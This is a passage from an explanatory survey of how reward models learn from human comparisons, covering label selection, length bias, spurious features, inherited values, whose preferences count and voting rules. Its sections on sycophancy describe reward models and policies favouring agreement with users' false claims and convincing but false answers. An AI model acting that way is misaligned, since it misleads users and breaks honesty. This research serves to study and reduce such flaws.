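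After three rounds, DEPO had a win rate of 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 36.1% for online DPO. Two earlier methods with exploration bonuses, XPO and POPO, reached 38.2% and 40.1%. When the reward model that supplied the labels was also the judge, DEPO beat online DPO by only 1.6 points. With labels based on test results, DEPO solved 62.5% of easy programming problems and online DPO solved 57.6%.

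It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from tracking past comparisons. With the default settings, a typical bonus is at most about 0.02. The bonus enters the objective inside a logistic function, so a bonus of that size changes the strength of the resulting update by no more than 2%. The added term also makes sampled answers more likely regardless of how unfamiliar they are, which may explain more of the improvement.

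### Dividing the labelling between people and models

A developer can also choose who labels each pair. Liu and colleagues describe a method that selects conversations and annotators together, using D-optimality for both. Other researchers have a language model label most pairs and ask people to label only the rest.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, try to send people the pairs that GPT-4o has probably labelled wrongly. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. They keep the labels with the strongest agreement and reverse those with the strongest disagreement. People label pairs where the disagreement is less extreme. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels that seem most reliable.

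On HH-RLHF, people labelled 6% of the pairs, or about 9,700, and accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced only about a sixteenth of that improvement. On Reddit summaries, 7% of the labels, or about 6,500, raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

An accuracy of 89.6% is suspiciously high for HH-RLHF, where annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. It is that high because Xu and colleagues altered the human labels. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that differed from its prediction, 25% of the labels on HH-RLHF and 20% on the summaries. They used the altered labels both as the "human" labels and as the correct answers in the test. If the method's errors were unrelated to the reversals, 89.6% agreement with the altered labels would mean about 70% agreement with the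 original ones.

The experiment therefore shows that a small share of labels can recover the judgements of a reward model already trained on all of them. Real labellers would probably help less, because the pairs that are hard for a model to rank are often ones that people disagree about, and the reversals removed much of that disagreement.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on the HH-RLHF pairs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the model before preference training. The policy trained with their method won 58.1% of the time, against 49.2% for the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels alone and 51.0% for the one trained on the original human labels. But a policy trained on the altered human labels without any selection won 55.7% of the time, so reversing labels may account for about two-thirds of the method's lead over the original labels.

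The human labels were still essential. When the loop started from GPT-4o mini's labels and ran without people, accuracy was still about 75% after five rounds, so the loop could not correct itself. Adding human labels, but neither repeating them nor removing doubtful machine labels, did no better. A few thousand human labels can easily have no effect when far more machine labels contradict them. The full method reached 87.7%.

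In a test with human judges, a policy trained on labels that Galatolo and Beloucif had generated from 500 human comparisons beat one trained on all 50,000 original labels 76% of the time. The judges compared only 250 pairs of answers across all the settings tested, so this is weak evidence.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to find the reward model's weaknesses. When the reward model misjudges a pair that people have checked, the system looks for up to eight similar unchecked pairs. Several language models then label these pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their prompts. In a test of one round, filtering new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the prompts improved the language models' result by 0.9 points.

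The help annotators received mattered even more. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when annotators also had detailed guidelines, search engines and language models. A developer with a small labelling budget might therefore gain more by helping people judge each pair well than by refining the rule that selects the pairs.

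## What a reward model can learn in place of the intended preference

A few hundred comparisons usually leave the reward function underdetermined, meaning that many different functions fit them. These functions agree about the answers people judged but can disagree widely about the answers a policy writes later. Where the comparisons don't determine which answer is better, the reward model often relies on a simple feature such as length, or on values the underlying language model acquired in pretraining. In other cases the comparisons themselves are misleading, because people rewarded flattery or could not tell which answer was right.

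### When two explanations fit the same labels

Suppose people want accurate answers, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 95% of pairs. A reward model could fit most of the labels by rewarding either accuracy or length. Only pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter can distinguish the two, and 200 comparisons include about ten such pairs. If a quarter of all labels are wrong at random, there is about an 8% chance that five or fewer of those ten favour accuracy. With 1,000 comparisons, there are about 50 such pairs, and the chance that half or fewer favour accuracy drops to about 1 in 8,000.

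A partial mistake is more likely than a complete one. Suppose six of the ten labels favour accuracy, and that three-quarters of the other 190 favour the answer that is both longer and more accurate. A Bradley-Terry model with one weight for each feature then has to satisfy

accuracy weight + length weight = log(3) = 1.10

accuracy weight − length weight = log(6/4) = 0.41.

The reward model gives accuracy a weight of 0.75 and length a weight of 0.35, so length gets about a third of the total although nobody cares about it. The chance of a result at least this bad is 22%. Testing on another 200 comparisons would hardly help detect this, because a reward model that rewarded only length and one that rewarded only accuracy would disagree on about ten of them.

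If the two features never come apart in the sample, only the first equation remains. Weights of 1.10 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and 1.10, and a million more labels of the same kind would not change that. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024)

 gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained there can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. The paper uses the term "reward confusion" for mistakes of this kind in reward learning.

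Even a slight accidental correlation can distort the reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes a simulated robot arm whose true reward depends only on the distance from its tip to a target and a penalty for effort. The learned reward also rose slightly with joint speed, because the training data contained a few too many states with both fast joints and high true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs generally helped, but not in a feeding task, because the misleading correlation there involved the spoon's distance from its target, an input the reward model needed.

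Eisenstein and colleagues measured underdetermination in language models, using about 22,000 of Bai's human comparisons. They pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned five reward models from each. At 770 million parameters, the 25 reward models averaged 68.5% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Although some of those differences were probably near-ties, reward models from other pretraining runs scored a model's top answer clearly lower than that model did.

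### Length

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models learn in place of quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and used each one to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO. They then compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO to see how much of the gain in reward remained. They also trained policies without a reward model, using a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Automatic judges compared both kinds of policy with the starting model.

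| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People | Forum votes | A model told to write good and bad replies |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
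| Win rate with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward model can come to rely on a weak cue if everything else is harder to learn. People chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet length came to dominate the reward. Singhal and colleagues found a likely reason in the training records. The reward models stayed unsure about most pairs, and their few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

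The judges may have favoured long answers, but that cannot fully explain the results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though the chosen answers were longer than those from the length-only policy.

The obvious remedy for length bias is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the reward's correlation with length but also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. On Stack Exchange, balancing produced a policy that wrote shorter answers and beat the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time.

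Developers have since curated their data to counter the bias towards long answers, and some newer reward models now have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. The oldest reward model favoured padding. Several newer ones penalised it, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

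A simple correlation between reward and length can hide overcorrection for length. One of the newer models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, tended to give longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27, even though it overcorrected for length in the mathematics test. This makes it harder to interpret the result in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), where debiasing lowered the correlation only from 0.53 to 0.47. Some of the remaining correlation may have reflected a justified preference for fuller answers.

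Fein and colleagues correct length bias inside a finished reward model. They average the model's activations over padded correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p in the space of activations. Before the scoring head reads an answer's activations h, they replace them with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes whatever lies along that direction. No person has to compare anything, because the mathematics problems have known answers. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions, the average correlation with length within each problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced a bias against answers that begin with an admission of uncertainty. An older method, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and discards the length output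 before training the policy, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains.

### Pairs built to separate features

A developer can also construct the comparisons that a random sample lacks. In the example with accuracy and length, 50 pairs written so that the accurate answer is shorter would provide as much evidence for distinguishing the two preferences as 1,000 ordinary comparisons.

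Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differed, as far as possible, in only one of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They made the pairs by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions per feature. In one pair, the specific answer said that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version said that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

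The reward models' preferences differed from people's on 39.4% of pairs on average. The rate was more than half for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for lists. The models were all trained on the same public mixture of human and machine labels. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that mixture, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54% of the time. As with length, the models learned a strong preference from a slight imbalance in the data.

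Bharadwaj and colleagues then added constructed pairs to the training data, with the exaggerated version marked as worse. Disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench held up. The improvement is modest and covers only the features the researchers chose to test.

### Situations too rare to appear

A small set may contain no example of an important situation, such as a user who mentions stroke symptoms while asking about something else. If a situation arises once in 1,000 prompts, 1,000 randomly chosen comparisons have a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of not including it. If 100 different situations are each this rare, the set will leave out about 37 of them. A 95% chance of including a given situation at least once takes about 3,000 comparisons. One label is weak evidence when a quarter of labels are wrong, and collecting ten labels for that situation would take about 10,000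 comparisons on average.

More data repairs this failure, but random sampling is a very inefficient way to get it. Twenty comparisons on prompts written for the purpose provide twice as many relevant labels as 10,000 random ones, but the developer has to know which situations to write about. *Skywork-Reward-V2* shows one way to find them, which is to search for unchecked pairs that resemble the reward model's known mistakes. This only works once at least one mistake has been found.

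### Values inherited from the base model

Where comparisons are missing, a reward model's scores reflect the existing biases of the language model it was built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

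The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to these words before any preference training.

To see whether training on comparisons could remove the difference, the team trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings, on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from public mixtures of human and machine labels. More comparisons reduced the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 to make it small. Repeating the same data helped much less. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the difference stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others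 after 100,000 comparisons.

Nobody has run this test with 1,000 comparisons, but the trend suggests that such a small set would leave the base model's values almost unchanged. Comparisons about summaries or code probably provide little information about love and freedom, which would make this a version of the rare-case problem. If so, a few hundred comparisons that set one value against another might change those values more than 100,000 general ones. A developer can also test several base models before choosing one.

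One-word replies are an artificial test, and the experiments do not show how far these preferences affect paragraphs of ordinary advice.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a logistic regression estimated how well each feature predicted which reply people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful replies.

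Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. It uses three datasets with human labels and an automatic grader that rates how far each reply agrees with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected reply did, minus how often it agreed less.

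| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable when the users' claims in the dataset are mostly correct. But a reward model trained on this data can learn to reward agreement instead of truth, because both rules fit the data equally well. More comparisons in which the user is mistaken would distinguish the two rules, provided that the labellers prefer the correction.

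Labels were more sycophantic in Chatbot Arena than in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The contrast fits a conjecture in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that labels are more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

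Shapira and colleagues also worked out when biased labels make a policy more sycophantic. Only pairs that set an agreeing reply against a correcting one matter. With unlimited data and a Bradley-Terry model that fits people's choices, the learned reward favours agreement on average if the mean over such pairs of

log(P / (1 − P))

is positive, where P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing reply. A majority for agreement is not enough. If people choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs and 2% of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the nine pairs contribute 3.65 to the sum and the tenth contributes −3.89, so the reward favours correction. Because the result assumes unlimited data, it also shows that collecting more labels from the same people cannot remove their bias.

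To see how often real reward models favour agreement, researchers wrote prompts that each contained a user's mistake, then generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, the replies chosen by best-of-n sampling became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

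Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false claim. In the notation used for the KL-regularised objective, the smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

β log(M_agree / M_correct),

or zero if this is negative. Each M is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing or correcting replies. The penalty keeps agreement from becoming more common than it was in the reference model, and changes the policy as little as possible otherwise. It requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to recognise false claims, and the team has not trained a policy with it.

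It would also leave in place any sycophancy the reference model already has, which may be most of the final model's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three openly documented models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. However, the earlier stage used many answers written by other companies' models, which had already been through preference training. The preferred replies in the three models' preference data also looked more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' activations.

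Current reward models still sometimes prefer agreement with the user to a correct answer. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Even the three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which was trained on 26 million comparisons, did so 24% to 43% of the time. Removing a single direction from the activations worked for length bias, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage.

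### Answers that people cannot check

People sometimes prefer a false answer because it is convincing and they cannot check it. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a reply that endorsed it. The endorsing reply was the one that a reward model rated most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

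None of these people had stated the misconception, so wanting their own views confirmed cannot be the main explanation. Replies optimised this heavily are more persuasive than most answers in a preference dataset, but a policy trained against a reward model may learn to write replies like them.

The reward model behind Claude 2, trained on both human and machine labels, had the same weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the false reply to the helpful correction almost half the time. Sharma and colleagues also had it choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic. About 75% of its choices on these misconceptions still endorsed the false belief, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

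Errors like these do not average out. In the example with accuracy and length, suppose people cannot check the ten pairs in which the long answer is wrong, and pick the accurate answer in those pairs only 40% of the time. With 200 comparisons, there is still a 17% chance that people pick the accurate answer in most of those pairs. With 1,000 comparisons, that chance falls to 6%. Asking five people about each pair and taking the majority makes matters worse, because the majority picks the accurate answer only 32% of the time.

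Improving the conditions in which people judge can help even when collecting more judgements does not. If giving people sources and time, as the WebGPT project did, raised their accuracy on those ten pairs from 40% to 75%, additional labels would again favour the accurate answers. For a small set, 200 comparisons that people have properly checked may therefore be more useful than 1,000 that they have not.

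## Whose preferences a small sample represents

A preference set is a sample of people as well as comparisons, and many comparisons can come from few people. Suppose 20 labellers, picked at random from the population, judge 50 pairs each. The developer then has 1,000 comparisons, but there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the labellers belongs to a given group making up 5% of the population. If each labeller judged 500 pairs instead, the set would be ten times larger but that chance would be unchanged. Reducing it below 5% takes at least 59 labellers, regardless of how many pairs each one judges.

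When there are too few labellers, most of them can also prefer the opposite of what most of the population prefers, even if the population's split is large. If 60% of the population always prefer one kind of answer, there is a 13% chance that most of the 20 labellers prefer the other kind. With 1,000 labellers who judge one pair each, the chance is practically zero.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested how well a language model chosen by a small group suits everyone else. Their 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, rated replies from 21 models in 8,011 conversations. From the British and American participants, the team repeatedly selected 10 to 100 people at random, found the model that this group rated highest, and checked how much everyone else liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population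 liked less. All-male groups tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white Americans worse off.

Recruiting many people need not cost much more than recruiting a few. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so wages for all 1,500 came to about £16,000. However, they received no guidelines about what makes a good reply, and a developer who wants labellers to follow detailed guidelines has to train each new person.

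### What one reward does with disagreement

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split with a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective writes A 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a more typical setting, it writes A 98% of the time.

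*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. With no KL penalty, a 51% majority for A is enough to make the policy write A every time. The reference model can also bias the policy. If it already writes A 90% of the time, the best policy at β = 1 writes A 93% of the time, even though the reward model has measured the 60–40 split perfectly. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which in theory makes the policy reproduce the split exactly. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, their method reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

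Writing A 98% of the time may be a fault, depending partly on why 40% of the labels favor B. If the two answers are almost equally good and each person would pick A six times out of ten, a policy that nearly always writes A harms nobody. But if 40% of people always prefer B, they almost never get the answer they want. The labels look the same in both cases if each person judges the pair once. Asking people again would distinguish the cases, because people with fixed preferences would repeat their choice every time, while people who pick A at random six times out of ten would repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

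Even when preferences are fixed, there is a good case for majority rule. If 60% of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B, a policy that always writes A gives 60% of them the answer they prefer, while one that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time does so for only 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Reproducing the split is also a bad idea when one answer is wrong. If 40% of labellers had chosen the reply naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president, nobody would benefit from a policy that named him 40% of the time. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) add in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that one policy for everybody may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

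The case against majority rule is strongest when the same people lose every time. If the 40% are different people on each question, everyone gets the answer they prefer about 60% of the time, but if they are always the same people, they get it only about 2% of the time. Majority rule also ignores how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. In the example, 80% of its users have high incomes. If the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and annoys everyone else by 1 point, including it brings an average benefit of 1.2 points, but 80% of users would vote to leave it out. The paper also warns that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if it means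 serving the people with the most extreme views.

### Preference learning as a vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the student's income in this example hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The labeller's identity, mood and instructions are usually hidden context too. The team proved that, when there is hidden context, a reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer any score.

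When the training loss is at its minimum, the reward model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its opponents, equals the answer's actual average win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate, so answers with higher actual win rates get higher scores. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward ranks answers the same way.

With two answers, the Borda count gives the same result as majority rule, but with three it can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue wins six and green wins two. The reward model would therefore favour red, although three of the five people like blue best. Red is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks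 it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count generally favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics of the Borda count object that this rewards blandness.

Developers can change the voting rule without realising it. To reduce noise, many collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests, so it would come first under this rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces training losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose one deliberately.

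A less defensible property of the Borda count is that people can gain by lying about their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely claim to prefer green to red, red's total falls from seven to four and blue wins. Another is that the result can depend on which answers the developer samples. In one of Shirali's examples, two equally large groups give the first answer an average reward of 4.5 and the second an average of 5. The second answer ranks higher, as it should, when a third answer makes up 2% of the samples, but the first ranks higher when the third makes up 4%, and no amount of extra data corrects this. Near-copies of an answer can distort the scores in a similar way, which matters because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words.

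Small preference sets often require a reward model with few trainable weights, such as a linear head on fixed features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear head of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every labeller prefers the second. All the comparisons share the same weights, so fitting the other pairs can make the model rank this pair incorrectly.

Sometimes no ranking can match the majority's choices. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. One proposal is a maximal lottery, which picks answers at random with probabilities chosen so that no other policy would beat it in a vote. In a cycle like this, it can spread probability over all three answers. But it doesn't protect an ordinary minority. If A and B are the only answers and 60% of people prefer A, the lottery always picks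 A.

### What a second comparison from each person adds

No voting rule can recover how strongly people feel from one comparison per person. Suppose half the population strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. The labels would split 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons with hidden context cannot, in general, determine which answer has the highest average value to people, no matter how many are collected.

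Average satisfaction can fall far below the best achievable. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average its policy achieves. Suppose satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply people's choices depend on it. According to Halpern and colleagues, when η is large, any rule that uses one comparison per person has a distortion of at least about η/2 in the worst case. Always choosing the Borda winner can lead to at least twice that distortion. The more reliably people choose the answer they like better, the less can be learned from their choices about how much better they like it.

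Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Shirali and colleagues designed a correction to DPO that also needs only two comparisons from each person. To collect 1,000 comparisons this way, a developer would ask 500 people for two each instead of 1,000 people for one each. The developer would also have to record which labels came from the same person, and many public datasets don't include this information.

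### How much people differ

PRISM's participants often disagreed about which model was best. PaLM 2 fell four places in a ranking based only on Americans' ratings, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants from Africa. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice among four models. Rankings based on random groups of 100 people were also noisy, so some of the differences between regions may be due to chance.

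*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared people's preferences with the answers language models give. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. These values included secular versus traditional ones, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range of the models' answers.

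Recruiting a representative group of labellers does not help if the answers they compare are all alike. One of Zhang's examples is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, labellers who would prefer a religious reply cannot express that preference. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one with traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

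The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons. In a separate test, policies learned all four kinds of values better from one model's deliberately varied answers than from the ordinary answers of 21 models.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings of each answer to open-ended questions and found that existing reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well on the answers people disagreed about most.

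### When a choice does not reflect a settled preference

Some disagreement has little to do with people's values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One PRISM participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team found 44 cases in which a participant's ratings differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person probably had no real preference.

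The wording of a prompt also affects how people rate it. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, includes three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing. In 17% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One participant gave 100 to a request for help in bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

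The less consistent half of the participants rated prompts as less harmful by 13 points on average, and removing inconsistent participants changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels rather than averaging out. But part of the link may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100, the harmful end, has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent participants could therefore remove the more permissive ones, which would change whose values the data represent.

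Labellers who answer consistently may still be judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Each could repeat their own answers every time, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Clearer instructions would resolve it, but training a separate reward model for each labeller would preserve the misunderstanding.

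Instructions can also change people's choices while their goals stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants a simple driving game in which each move loses a point, each coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. Participants then compared short clips of play. Some clips scored more points by collecting coins, while others showed better progress towards the goal. An algorithm that assumes people judge clips by points will misinterpret the choices of people who judge by the quality of the decisions.

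The researchers tried to make people's choices fit whichever assumption the algorithm used. In a test with 124 participants, displaying the relevant number beside each clip worked for both assumptions. Training people to calculate that number also worked for both, with ten participants in each condition. Only the training on points carried over to a new game, perhaps because judging decisions was more tiring. Changing only the question's wording had weaker and less consistent effects.

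A better fit did not always produce a better reward. Training people to judge by decisions helped the algorithm learn rewards that led to good play, but training them to judge by points led to worse results. The researchers could check this because they had set the game's true reward. Developers of language models have no true reward to compare against, so they cannot easily tell whether an instruction has helped labellers express their preferences or has replaced those preferences.

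### Several reward models, or one for each person

The most direct way to represent different groups is to train a reward model for each, which requires enough labels from every group. In a random sample of 1,000 comparisons, a group that makes up 5% of the population will supply only about 50. Collecting 1,000 from that group by random sampling would take about 20,000 comparisons in total. Recruiting members of the group deliberately is far cheaper, if the developer knows which groups matter.

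If everyone uses the same policy, the developer still has to combine the rewards. Comparisons leave each group's absolute rewards undetermined, so the developer cannot use them to identify the worst-off group and choose the answer that is best for it, even if that seems fair. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, only weighted averages avoid this problem. But people who choose more consistently have more influence on an average, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them larger reward differences.

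Siththaranjan's team proposes a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range can be a sign that hidden context matters. They tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, using prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time. Judging each reply by the low end of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method needs no extra labels, but it cannot detect disagreement with people who are missing from the sample.

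Personalised reward models try to learn what each user wants from a few examples. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives person h the reward

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where φ is a list of features learned from many people's comparisons and w_h is that person's own list of weights. A new user's labels only have to determine the weights. For the user struggling with a loss, one feature might describe how religious a reply is, with a positive weight for some people and a negative one for others.

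*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) supplements each person's labels with a large pool of unlabelled answers. Its reward model learns a threshold for each person, then labels answers clearly above or below it as good or bad for that person. The table shows how accurately the model predicted real people's choices.

| Dataset | Comparisons per person | One shared reward model | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
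| Reddit summaries | 100 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 25 | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, new users | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The Arena results varied by two or three points between runs, about as much as the improvement. On the summaries, most of the gain came from personalisation, since the method from *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reached 70.0% without using the unlabelled answers. However, 1,000 comparisons cover only ten people at 100 each. They cover 83 people at 12 each, but this requires enough existing data from other people to learn the shared features.

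Personalised models do not always use what they learn about a person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several of them by replacing each user's weights or examples with another user's. The swap changed the quality of the selected texts, measured by word overlap with a reference text, by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers can run the same test cheaply before paying for more labels from each user.

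### Letting the public choose the principles

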